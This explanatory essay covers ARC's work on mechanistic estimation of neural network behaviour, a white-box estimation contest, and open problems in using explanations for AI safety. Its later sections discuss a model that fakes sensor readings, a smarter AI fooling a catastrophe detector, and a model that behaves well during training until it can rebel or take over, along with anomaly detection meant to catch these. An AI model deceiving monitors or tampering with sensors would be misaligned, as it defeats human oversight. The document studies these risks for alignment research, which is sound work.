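ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its summary of the 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues, compares the research plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

The paper covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with n inputs, n neurons in every layer and n outputs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. Each input is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average value of each output over these inputs, given the weights.

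Wu and colleagues' sample-free procedure is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues tried on Boolean circuits in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. Groups of neurons also have joint cumulants, the simplest of which is the covariance of two neurons. In a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the second are zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

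The method works through the network one layer at a time.

1. Start from the inputs, which all have mean 0 and variance 1 and are unrelated to each other.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums in the next layer. Exact formulas give these from the cumulants of the terms.
3. Treat the sums as approximately normal, correct for the most important higher cumulants, and calculate the cumulants of the values after ReLU.
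4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, and read off the means of the outputs.

### One layer by hand

A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose first layer applies ReLU to each to give h₁ and h₂. The average of h₁ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Its average square is 0.5, because ReLU keeps half of the distribution. The variance is therefore exactly 0.5 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, and the same holds for h₂.

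Suppose a neuron in the second layer computes h₁ − h₂ and applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If the difference were normally distributed, its average after ReLU would be 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true average is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the normal estimate is 17% too high.

The error arises because the difference isn't normal. It is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. Its third cumulant is zero by symmetry, but its fourth is 0.559. The standard correction for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate by 0.017 to 0.313, which is still 11% too high.

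Wider networks reduce this problem, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal. If the neuron added 128 values like h₁ and subtracted another 128, the same correction would change the estimate by about 0.04% instead of 5%.

The covariances matter too. Suppose x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.5, as two neurons deeper in a network might if they shared inputs. Then h₁ and h₂ would have a covariance of 0.145, and the variance of their difference would be 0.682 − 2 × 0.145 = 0.391. The true average would be 0.199. The normal approximation would give 0.249 with the covariance included, and would still give 0.329 without it.

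### The speed-up and its conditions

Sampling needs about 1/ε² random inputs to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Running the network on each input involves multiplying by n × n weight matrices, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². The best algorithm in the paper reaches an error of the same order in time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster.

This holds when the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, and when ε² shrinks like 1/nᵏ for some k of at least 2. The second condition limits the result to precise estimates, comparable to sampling with about a million inputs or more at a width of 1,000. The condition is natural because with ε² = 1/n², the algorithm's time limit is proportional to n³, as is the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices by the ordinary method. Updating all the covariances alone takes about that long.

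The theorem is an average-case result about random weights. It also leaves out constant factors, so it guarantees an advantage only for wide enough networks. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the errors on ReLU networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers. Their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. However, the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not tried to optimise the code for the hardware.

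The advantage was greater for rare outputs. The algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs. With N at one million, that would be a probability of one in 100 million.

The researchers also tried training a network against an estimate, as ARC hopes to do one day for rare catastrophes. They took two networks of different widths, estimated how far apart their outputs were, and adjusted one network to reduce the estimate. This worked but did not outperform ordinary training.

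### What happens in deeper networks

Cumulant propagation needs more compute and becomes less accurate as depth increases, and ARC's open problems include matching sampling when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width. Sampling doesn't have this difficulty because it runs the real network, whereas cumulant propagation makes a small approximation at every layer and feeds the result into the next.

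Contestants in a later ARC competition measured the decline. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), collected the published results. As the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, then 16, then 32, the error of the third-order method rose by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, or nearly 300 in total. A fourth-order version used up 61.5 gigabytes of memory at 16 layers, and at 32 layers it crashed a machine with 122 gigabytes.

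The contestant who took these measurements, hyojun_kwon, found that in such networks an error in the mean passes from layer to layer at almost its full size, so each layer's new error adds to those before it. Another team noticed that neurons whose sums are close to zero tend to cross zero together, and do so more in later layers. A method that approximates each neuron's distribution separately can't represent this dependence.

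In a trained network, particular higher-order relations may matter much more than they do by chance in a random one, and there are far too many higher-order relations to track them all. ARC suspects that advice built up during training could identify the important ones, but it has not yet developed a method for doing this.

### Three trained models

In January 2026, ARC published a collection of models it had trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, making them roughly a billion times smaller than a large language model. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three in detail. Each reads a sequence of numbers one at a time, updates a few neurons that serve as its memory, and then scores every position. The position of the second-largest number should get the highest score.

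ARC treats an explanation of such a model as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. One test is whether the estimate matches sampling, as in the matching sampling principle. The other test, surprise accounting, is stricter and defines what ARC means by "full understanding".

A result with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise. ARC adds the surprise in the checks an explanation relies on, which could have come out differently, to any surprise that remains in the model's accuracy after those checks. It counts a model as fully understood if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. This applies Hilton's measure of coincidences to a trained model.

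The smallest of the three models has two memory neurons and 10 parameters, and it reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Since there are only two, it has to identify the smaller one. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

In an ideal version of the model, the two neurons hold max(x₀, 0) and max(−x₀, 0) after the first number, then max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and max(x₀ − x₁, 0) after the second. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second neuron minus the first. With 3 and 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the model correctly picks the first position. All the weights in this version are +1 or −1, and it never makes a mistake.

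The trained model only approximates this. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive numbers a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. ARC explained the model's accuracy as follows.

| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons so that the input weights are +1 or −1, which is possible for any such model | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of four of them is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
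| Deduce the arrangement of the six regions | 0 |
| In four regions, check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger | 4 |
| In the other two, check that a₀ and a₁ agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ | about 22 |
| Compare the predicted accuracy with the actual accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The model makes its mistakes in the last two regions, where its decision boundary differs slightly from the line x₀ = x₁. The gap between the boundary and the line contains about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ inputs, or 1 in 13,000. ARC calculated this figure with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

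ARC says that the 40 bits "plausibly" match the optimisation that selected the model, but it did not measure that optimisation. The only firm limit it gives is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per parameter. The conclusion that the model is fully understood is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how much selection the training involved.

The second model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this model, but they are less sure than with the first. They also used what they had learned to build a model by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

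The third model has 16 memory neurons and 432 parameters, and it picks the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the largest number so far, excluding one particular position. The researchers extended this pattern to build a 22-neuron model that reaches 99% accuracy.

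They still could not explain the trained model. Most of its other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate into simple parts, and nobody has matched them to neurons in the handmade version. The researchers also could not say how much the small errors in their description affected the model's accuracy. ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for this model that is as efficient as sampling, which it would consider a major breakthrough. It suggested averaging the squared error over many copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess would not pass.

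The 432-parameter model is a useful check on ordinary claims to understand a network. The researchers could describe several of its parts and build a more accurate replacement, but they couldn't calculate the original's accuracy. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives an example with a much larger model. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but he can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He sees no hope of explaining the result "any time soon".

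### The contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron, although only the last layer counts towards the main score. ARC was very confident that people could significantly improve on its methods. The rules allowed any approach, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

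| Round | Width | Layers | Budget per network, in arithmetic operations | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Running the Phase 1 network once takes about 4.2 million operations, so the budget allows around 65,000 runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) notes that the reference answers, which come from very large samples, took about 15,000 times as much computing as this budget allows. Phase 2 also allows around 65,000 runs, because the budget grew with the size of the network.

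According to AIcrowd, the score for each network is

mean squared error × max(f, C/B),

where C is the computing the program used, B is the budget, and f is a floor that stops very cheap but inaccurate programs from winning. The first published rules set f at 0.5, while contestants in Phase 1 reported 0.1. Lower scores are better. Above the floor, a sampler gains nothing by drawing more samples, because doubling their number halves the error and doubles the cost. To improve the score, contestants have to get more accuracy out of each operation. A program that exceeds the budget has its answers for that network replaced with zeros, which is disastrous for the average score.

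The public leaderboard does not decide the prizes. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner asked whether contestants could tune their programs to the public networks. The organisers answered that they would rerun selected entries on new networks and rank them only on those results.

No final ranking is available yet. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes the Phase 1 reruns as still in progress. The organisers have moved the Phase 2 deadline from 19 September to 17 October 2026. Until they publish the results, the evidence consists of public scores, the contestants' own descriptions, and one general statement from the organisers that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

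### Fixed sets of inputs

Many of the documented entries run every network on the same set of 66,048 inputs, apart from a possible rotation. The inputs were constructed in advance rather than chosen at random.

This approach relies on the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without added constants doubles its output. The length of the input therefore contributes a known factor, and a contestant only has to estimate the average over all directions. In two dimensions, the directions form a circle, which the contestant could represent with the six corners of a regular hexagon. With a corner at (1, 0), the average of x² over the corners is 1/2 and the average of x⁴ is 3/8, exactly as for the whole circle. The averages match for every polynomial up to degree 5, but the average of x⁶ is 0.344 over the corners and 0.3125 over the circle.

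ReLU isn't a polynomial, so averaging it over the hexagon's corners also gives the wrong value. The average of max(x, 0) over the circle is 0.318. The hexagon's average depends on its orientation, and is 0.333 with a corner at (1, 0) and 0.289 if the hexagon is turned by 30 degrees.

The contestants' inputs are the 256-dimensional equivalent of the hexagon. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) describes a set of inputs chosen without using the network's weights. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, skibidi toilet (2026) used essentially the same set in a random orientation and found a mean squared error about 2.3 times smaller than that of plain random sampling with the same number of inputs. The rest of the improvement came from exact formulas for the first layers, skipping neurons that are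 almost always 0, and arithmetic that takes less compute.

The table compares public scores from Phase 1. The cumulant entry is the best new cumulant method in jamesrahenry's update of the census.

| Entry | Main method | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| skibidi toilet | Fixed inputs | 0.86 |
| Team Puffi | Fixed inputs with an analytic correction | 0.91 |
| kaileh57 | Fixed inputs | 0.97 |
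| ely2sh | Fixed inputs | 1.08 |
| konstantin_baltsat | Fixed inputs | 1.44 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed inputs | 1.55 |
| Reference | Plain random sampling | 6.47 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Cumulant propagation | 16.5 |

In mid-August, konstantin_baltsat's entry was 40th on the public board. Another contestant calculated that a score of 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ would take about fifth place. The better fixed-input entries therefore probably finished between 5th and 40th on that board, with skye_nygaard's below them. These places only roughly indicate the final ranking, because the public board used only 50 networks and some teams submitted hundreds of entries. For example, skibidi toilet estimated that its entry would score about 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ on new networks, 25% worse than its public score.

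Little is known about the top entries. When the organisers rescored the public board at the end of Phase 1, two entries with scores far lower than any published method could explain disappeared from it. Most of the other leading contestants did not publish their methods.

### Are fixed inputs mechanistic?

Two contestants who used nearly the same fixed set of inputs described their methods differently. One called the switch from random inputs to the fixed set a "mechanistic step", while the other called the whole program "a sampling method". The organisers did not have to choose between these descriptions, because the rules allow both kinds of program.

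I think the second description is right under ARC's rule against generalizing from behaviour already seen. The program runs the network on 66,048 inputs and uses the average output to represent the network's behaviour on all the others. Fixing the inputs does not make this mechanistic, for the same reason that adding up the Liouville function from 1 to 1,000 would not be.

The method is partly deductive, because its answer would be provably exact if the network's output were a polynomial of degree 5 or less. But skibidi toilet found that about 64% of the variation in the output lies beyond degree 5. For that part, the program relies on the inputs being typical, and its errors depend on the orientation of the set, as they do for the hexagon. The exact formulas for the first layers are clearly mechanistic, so these entries are probably best described as sampling with some mechanistic corrections.

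The purely mechanistic entries did much worse at this depth. When skibidi toilet ran ARC's third-order method on the Phase 1 networks, the method needed three times the budget and had a mean squared error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling within the budget was 11 times more accurate. Team Puffi found a way to approximate the fourth-order cumulants with much less compute and reduced the third-order method's error by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a fixed set of inputs on the same networks.

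Cumulants were more useful when combined with sampling. Team Puffi also calculated what the ninth layer's averages should be, compared them with the averages from the fixed inputs, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This reduced the mean squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

None of this refutes the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists. But many people with strong incentives, and with AI systems writing much of their code, did not publish one for networks of this shape. One contestant also tested an estimator that was given every exact mean and covariance but still treated each sum as normal. It would have scored 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than any entry in the table. The methods' error therefore comes mainly from how they carry means and covariances through 32 layers, and less from the final step.

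### How the organisers responded

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks four times wider and half as deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The organisers did not ban sampling or fixed inputs. The new networks have a width-to-depth ratio of 64, up from 8, which matches the networks with four hidden layers on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. The organisers still expect 16 layers to be a challenge.

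The new width also makes the fixed sets less practical. A complete set has n(n + 2) inputs, which is 66,048 for a width of 256 and about 1.05 million for a width of 1,024. The smaller set almost exactly fits the Phase 1 budget, but the larger one has 16 times as many inputs as the Phase 2 budget allows at the usual compute per run. Contestants can use part of a set, but it loses some accuracy when incomplete. In one test by skibidi toilet, removing a quarter of the inputs raised the error by 44%, compared with the 33% expected from the reduced number of inputs alone.

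Other changes concerned how the contest measures computing. In Phase 1, contestants could run calculations outside the official operation counter, and these were measured by the time they took. skibidi toilet estimated that some calculations counted for 10 to 100 times less that way. Phase 2 prohibits calculations outside the counter. Even honest entries gained a lot from the details of the counter. skibidi toilet stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 64, which halved the amount counted for each operation and improved the score by a factor of two, more than all the later improvements to the method combined. skye_nygaard improved their score by a factor of 1.54, without changing the accuracy, by multiplying matrices in a way that counted as less computation.

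ARC also offers a prize in each phase for the best algorithmic contribution. In Phase 2, this prize goes to the entry that most advances research on mechanistic estimation, and the judges consider the ideas in the write-up as well as the score.

At least one early Phase 2 entry combines the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a program that gives 75% weight to an analytic estimate, which propagates means and covariances, and 25% to random sampling. The program scored 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 public networks using about 9% of the budget.

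## What a true conjecture would leave open about a real model

Even if someone proved both the matching sampling principle and the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a developer still could not call a newly trained language model safe. The developer would also need an explanation of that model, a description of the inputs it will receive, and a program that recognises a catastrophe.

Winer describes a plan ARC hopes to follow, in which an estimator would use advice gathered during training, and developers would train the model to lower the estimated rate of catastrophe. The plan depends on four claims besides the claim that good explanations exist.

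| Further claim | Is there a formal version? |
|---|---|
| Developers can find the explanation at an affordable cost | Yes, apart from the undefined word "mechanistic" |
| The estimate is right for real inputs | Only if someone assumes a family of input distributions |
| The event being estimated is the one people care about | No |
| The model's outputs look good for the right reasons | Only in a special case with a slow, trusted model |

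### Finding the explanation

Christiano gives less than even odds that finding explanations is feasible, but in *Returning to ARC* he argues from the history of mathematics that it is worth trying. People have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behavior, so perhaps it can find the explanations too.

A complete description of a network can exist without making the network's behavior easy to discover. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines everything about the network, but anyone who has only that program must repeat the whole training to learn how AlphaZero plays. Winer guesses that useful advice might add a longer program that runs faster, then an even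 longer one that runs faster still. This guess concerns the form of an explanation and includes no method for finding one.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that the search for explanations could be feasible. With a formal definition of an explanation and a program to check one, researchers could automate the search. If the explanation also had no more parameters than the model, trying every possible explanation would take no longer than trying every possible model. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument also requires that, after each step, a change of about the same size can update the explanation.

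Some explanations may be larger than the model they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes according to a fixed rule. Suppose a sensor on one cell often detects life exactly 200 steps after a sensor 50 cells away along the diagonal. The reason is the glider, a five-cell shape that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. ARC estimates that the rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, whereas the explanation for some other correlation might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that such a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it often forms by chance, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the model does should also find it.

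ARC said at the time that it had neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a compelling counterexample. It also identified a more basic question, whether anyone can efficiently distinguish between two different causes of the same result.

Prime numbers provide a test case. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every x. This gives a quick test, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes it for every x. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, which a small change to the test can distinguish. For 561, the improved test computes the remainders of powers of 2 and finds 67, whose square is 8 × 561 + 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 560 could have a square that leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime.

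Christiano wrote that an efficient test of this kind existed in every case he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, and he asked for counterexamples. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* nevertheless gives reasons to think pairs that can't be efficiently distinguished are possible in theory, and discusses four ways to deal with sensor tampering if such pairs exist. They would also matter outside work on explanations, because if nobody can efficiently distinguish a safe diamond from a well-faked one, even perfect labels would not be enough to train an honest reporter.

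Obfuscation could hide the structure of a model's weights from any efficient analysis, so ARC wants to watch the training. Winer's rough idea is that whenever the model learns a fact, the advice should gain it too. If the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the estimator can take the damage into account when the model proposes using the chemical.

This requires following training from the start. Matolcsi imagined ARC bringing a finished method to a company that only adds further training to a base model from 2024. ARC would have missed the period when most of the model's structure formed, and might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Most training also consists of predicting the next word of existing text, so the explanation would have to begin with why the model predicts text well, and be general enough to extend later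 to why it protects a diamond.

The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle formalizes much of this claim, but it assumes that the inputs come from a known distribution, which is not true of human-written text.

### Facts that nobody can deduce

A language model given "Barack" will probably predict "Obama". The model's weights contain this association but not the history that produced it. ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity, meaning that a system has to learn it from data rather than deduce it.

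Researchers who accept some facts without explanation have to decide which ones. If they also accept "the model behaves nicely when the prompt asks it to" as a regularity in the data, the explanation is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi described this in 2025 as his biggest fear about finding explanations.

At the time, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line. A scoring rule would reward explanations for covering important behavior, and an automatic search would improve the score until it ran out of computing time. Matolcsi used the term "capacity allocation" for the problem of directing this effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. But a rule that rewards the connection could lead the search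 to rediscover Newton's physics, and it might run out of time before reaching anything relevant to deception.

One reader answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent leads a model to memorise some facts and compress others, though nobody specifies which, so the search for explanations could follow the same choices. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent selects for changes that improve the model's predictions, and exposing a scheme doesn't improve predictions. The search would need some other basis for explaining the scheme while ignoring countless other details that don't affect performance.

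Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain purely computational systems completely, so only facts about an unknown input distribution may remain unexplained. He thinks this removes the need to allocate capacity inside the computation, because the estimator works through the unstructured details as far as its computing budget allows.

For real data, ARC would learn facts about the environment in the usual way, by training something to predict them. One such fact might be that a calculator gives correct answers. ARC would then take these facts as given and deduce how the model behaves. A preference for simple facts is supposed to exclude dangerous ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, but Christiano argues that "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

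Under this reply, developers still have to allocate capacity when they decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposes learning roughly the facts that the model learned, by learning everything needed to predict its training loss. He said that this part had received less attention than the rest. The preference for simple facts is also still an intuition. Nobody has stated, let alone proved, a condition under which an innocent set of facts is always simpler than one that conceals a deceptive model.

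Christiano acknowledged that the change makes ARC's agenda look much more ambitious, because it moves difficulty into the earlier task of explaining pure computations. If ARC fails, he expects it will probably fail there first. If it succeeds, he thinks it could test the approach to real data fairly quickly. Another ARC researcher had already agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic application must face the question, since any realistically dangerous model will have learned from empirical data. Matolcsi told Christiano he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively.

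Another reader of Matolcsi's post suggested making the whole problem formal by using a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, in place of the world. Someone in the thread answered that this "just passes the buck", because the generator must have learned from real data and its behavior would need explaining too. The reader replied that developers could explain the generator while training it, with little extra work, but agreed that the original difficulty would come up again there.

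Christiano's later position weakens this objection. Once the generator's weights are fixed, its tendency to write "Obama" after "Barack" is a fact about a computation, and an explanation can take the relevant weights as given. But an estimate for inputs produced by the generator is useful only if the model's real inputs resemble them, and analyzing the two networks cannot establish that.

Winer thinks ARC would need to assume something about the distribution in advance. A simple case shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose each input is a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. The model fails when the number exceeds 4, about once in 32,000 inputs. Only about one in 300 samples of 100 inputs will contain a failure. But the average of 100 inputs is typically within 0.1 of the true mean, and the formula for the normal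 distribution then gives a failure rate between about 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 21,000.

Now suppose one input in a thousand comes from a second source with a mean of 4. The true failure rate is then about 1 in 1,900, roughly 17 times the earlier rate. A sample of 100 will usually contain nothing from the second source, so the estimate will stay about the same. A more careful calculation that still assumed a normal distribution would not reveal the error.

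Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though he now regards working with it as a set of bounded technical questions. Some of these may be hard to keep bounded, because a model's environment includes people and other AIs. Matolcsi noted that people who don't know how food reaches shop shelves still explain its presence by saying that competent employees want it there. An explanation of the SmartVault can't rely on the same reasoning, because "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. Christiano agrees that if the AI builds another AI to do the job, both people and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. He does not claim that ARC's methods would guarantee the alignment of every later system.

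### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Low-probability estimation starts from a catastrophe detector, so what the estimate means for safety depends entirely on what the detector flags. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts in its account of the matching sampling principle that even a well-engineered detector would be imperfect, and that a smarter model could fool it. ARC's remedy is to give a weaker, trusted AI extra time to think, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone knows how much smarter an AI becomes by thinking for longer. He also asked why a trusted model should still be trustworthy after a very long debate with copies of itself.

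A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raises the more general objection that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the situation, so nobody can find it in the weights. Following an instruction literally might be helpful in one setting and negligent or manipulative in another. To judge whether an employee acted as a manager intended, we need to know why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected, and whether there was time to ask. The weights determine what the model computes, but many of these facts are outside both the instruction and the model.

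The commenter accepted that formal methods could help with narrower events. An estimator might show that a system rarely reads data without permission or takes an irreversible step without confirmation. People would still have to decide which of these events matter and whether the list is complete.

Christiano does not expect his tools to find "alignment" in a network either. He told another reader that the tools would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. Developers would instead use them to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. He expects that probability to rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, because a good explanation has to include whatever makes the bad outcome more likely.

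Christiano suggested asking what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. This partly answers the objection, since the investigators can supply the context that the weights lack. But their conclusions depend on human judgement, so the estimator would have to predict that judgement, which is an empirical matter. The question also fails if an investigation would not reveal the AI's takeover. Christiano thinks that answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but he called the approach "far from bulletproof".

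A commenter said that an internal signal labelled "diamond" might track real diamonds, pictures of diamonds, the habits of the people who labelled the training data, or some accidental feature. Christiano eventually wants to refer to the causes of what people observe, and not only to the observations. He hopes to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in those observations. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but says they are far from a complete story.

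Winer identifies a missing ingredient, "something to align to", which is a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting state of the world. He doubts that anyone can write down a short set of rules that captures morality, so current plans defer to someone's later judgement. In the version he finds most plausible, the AI keeps its users safe and helps them learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. The AI must then improve the world as those future selves would see it, without influencing them to approve of whatever it did. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects that it will be years before anyone can test techniques for it.

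### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In another approach, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, developers start by collecting situations in which they are confident that things went well, rather than by defining catastrophe. They find out why the model's outputs looked good in those situations, then check whether the same reason applies to each new case.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault to show how the same picture can have a different cause. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Later, a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. The camera still shows a diamond, but now because the robber studied the original and built something that looks the same. Even a replica with every atom in place would count as abnormal, because a diamond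 normally stays the same when small disturbances fail to rearrange its atoms, whereas this arrangement survived a large disturbance only because someone planned it.

Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing within the model, so it may pass a strange input and flag one that looks ordinary.

ARC's proposed procedure allows for a little undetected tampering in the training examples. Suppose the diamond appears safe for one reason in 60% of them, for a second reason in 39.5%, and for a third in 0.5%. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones account for less than 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% could therefore be the complete set of good ones. Only two sets cover that much, one with the first two reasons and one with all three. The procedure flags a new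 case that depends on the third reason, because the first set doesn't include it. A case that depends on the first or second reason passes, because both sets include those reasons.

This also flags honest reasons that were rare in training. ARC considers that problem manageable but novelty more serious. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering. One reader pointed out that the most valuable uses of AI may involve this kind of novelty. With a new cancer drug, people want the patient to look healthy on camera because the patient is healthy, which is the normal reason, but the drug has to make the patient healthy in a new way.

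A second sensor might help. Suppose the diamond rests on a pressure plate. If the diamond is safe, that fact explains both the picture and the weight, whether or not the defence was new. A robber has to fake the two readings separately, so they share a cause only further back, in the robber's plan. ARC would look for the nearest cause the two readings share. It put this idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

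In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi describes a related idea that ARC discussed, removing some of the AI's actions and predicting what the cameras would show. If an honest guard does only half its work, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. If the AI does only half its tampering, the cameras may contradict each other. But suppose a robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI protects them. Removing half the AI's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, so they contradict each other and the procedure flags an honest guard. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

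The same method is supposed to catch a model that behaves well only until it can safely rebel. Mark Xu of ARC described such a model on the podcast AXRP (2023), one that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder and, during training, always concludes that it couldn't. Xu wanted some guarantee that a model uses the same kinds of reasoning in new situations as it did in training.

Matolcsi objected that this model does use the same reasoning, because it always takes whatever action best serves its pursuit of power. ARC had originally hoped that the details would differ. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed. During a rebellion, they vary with its strategy. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the reasoning counts as the same depends on how finely one divides up reasons. A very fine division will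 flag many harmless novelties, while a coarse one will miss the rebellion. Matolcsi saw no reason why some level in between must avoid both problems.

ARC's general formulation leaves this choice open. It takes a function f that measures something about the model's output, a set of training inputs, and a new input x*. The question is how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f over the training inputs the normal reasons account for. Every part of that question has a definition except the phrase "the normal reasons account for".

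Safe distillation is a special case that avoids that phrase. Developers have a slow, trusted model and a faster, untrusted one, both trained for the same task. An anomaly is any input on which the two would give different answers, and the goal is to detect anomalies in about the time the fast model takes to run. The goal is precise, but Matolcsi doubts that anyone can achieve it in general. For example, the slow model could be an exhaustive search through every possible chess game, and the fast one a network that plays well. They will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to parts of the search.

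In 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research time on mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses explanations to detect anomalies. By 2026, Winer listed it as an optional ingredient and said ARC had mostly set it aside for now. It still has no well-defined conjecture, and he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. If ARC leaves it out, the catastrophe detector itself has to distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because someone has hacked the cameras.

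## Does formalization settle success or move the dispute?

If a method relies on a catastrophe detector, somebody still has to judge whether the detector is good enough. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* said that alignment researchers repeatedly leave the hard part to an abstraction, such as a reward function, a catastrophe detector or a distribution of inputs, then reason rigorously about the rest and hope the abstraction will provide most of the alignment.

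As an argument, the complaint goes like this:

1. A formal statement bears on alignment only through an adequacy claim, the informal claim that the statement, if true, would achieve the goal behind it.
2. People test an adequacy claim by looking for a plausible case in which the statement is true and the goal fails.
3. Therefore, they can call a formal programme successful only when serious effort has turned up no such case.

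The conclusion is the 2021 stopping rule, applied to definitions instead of training methods. If this argument is sound, formalization has moved the dispute about success without settling it.

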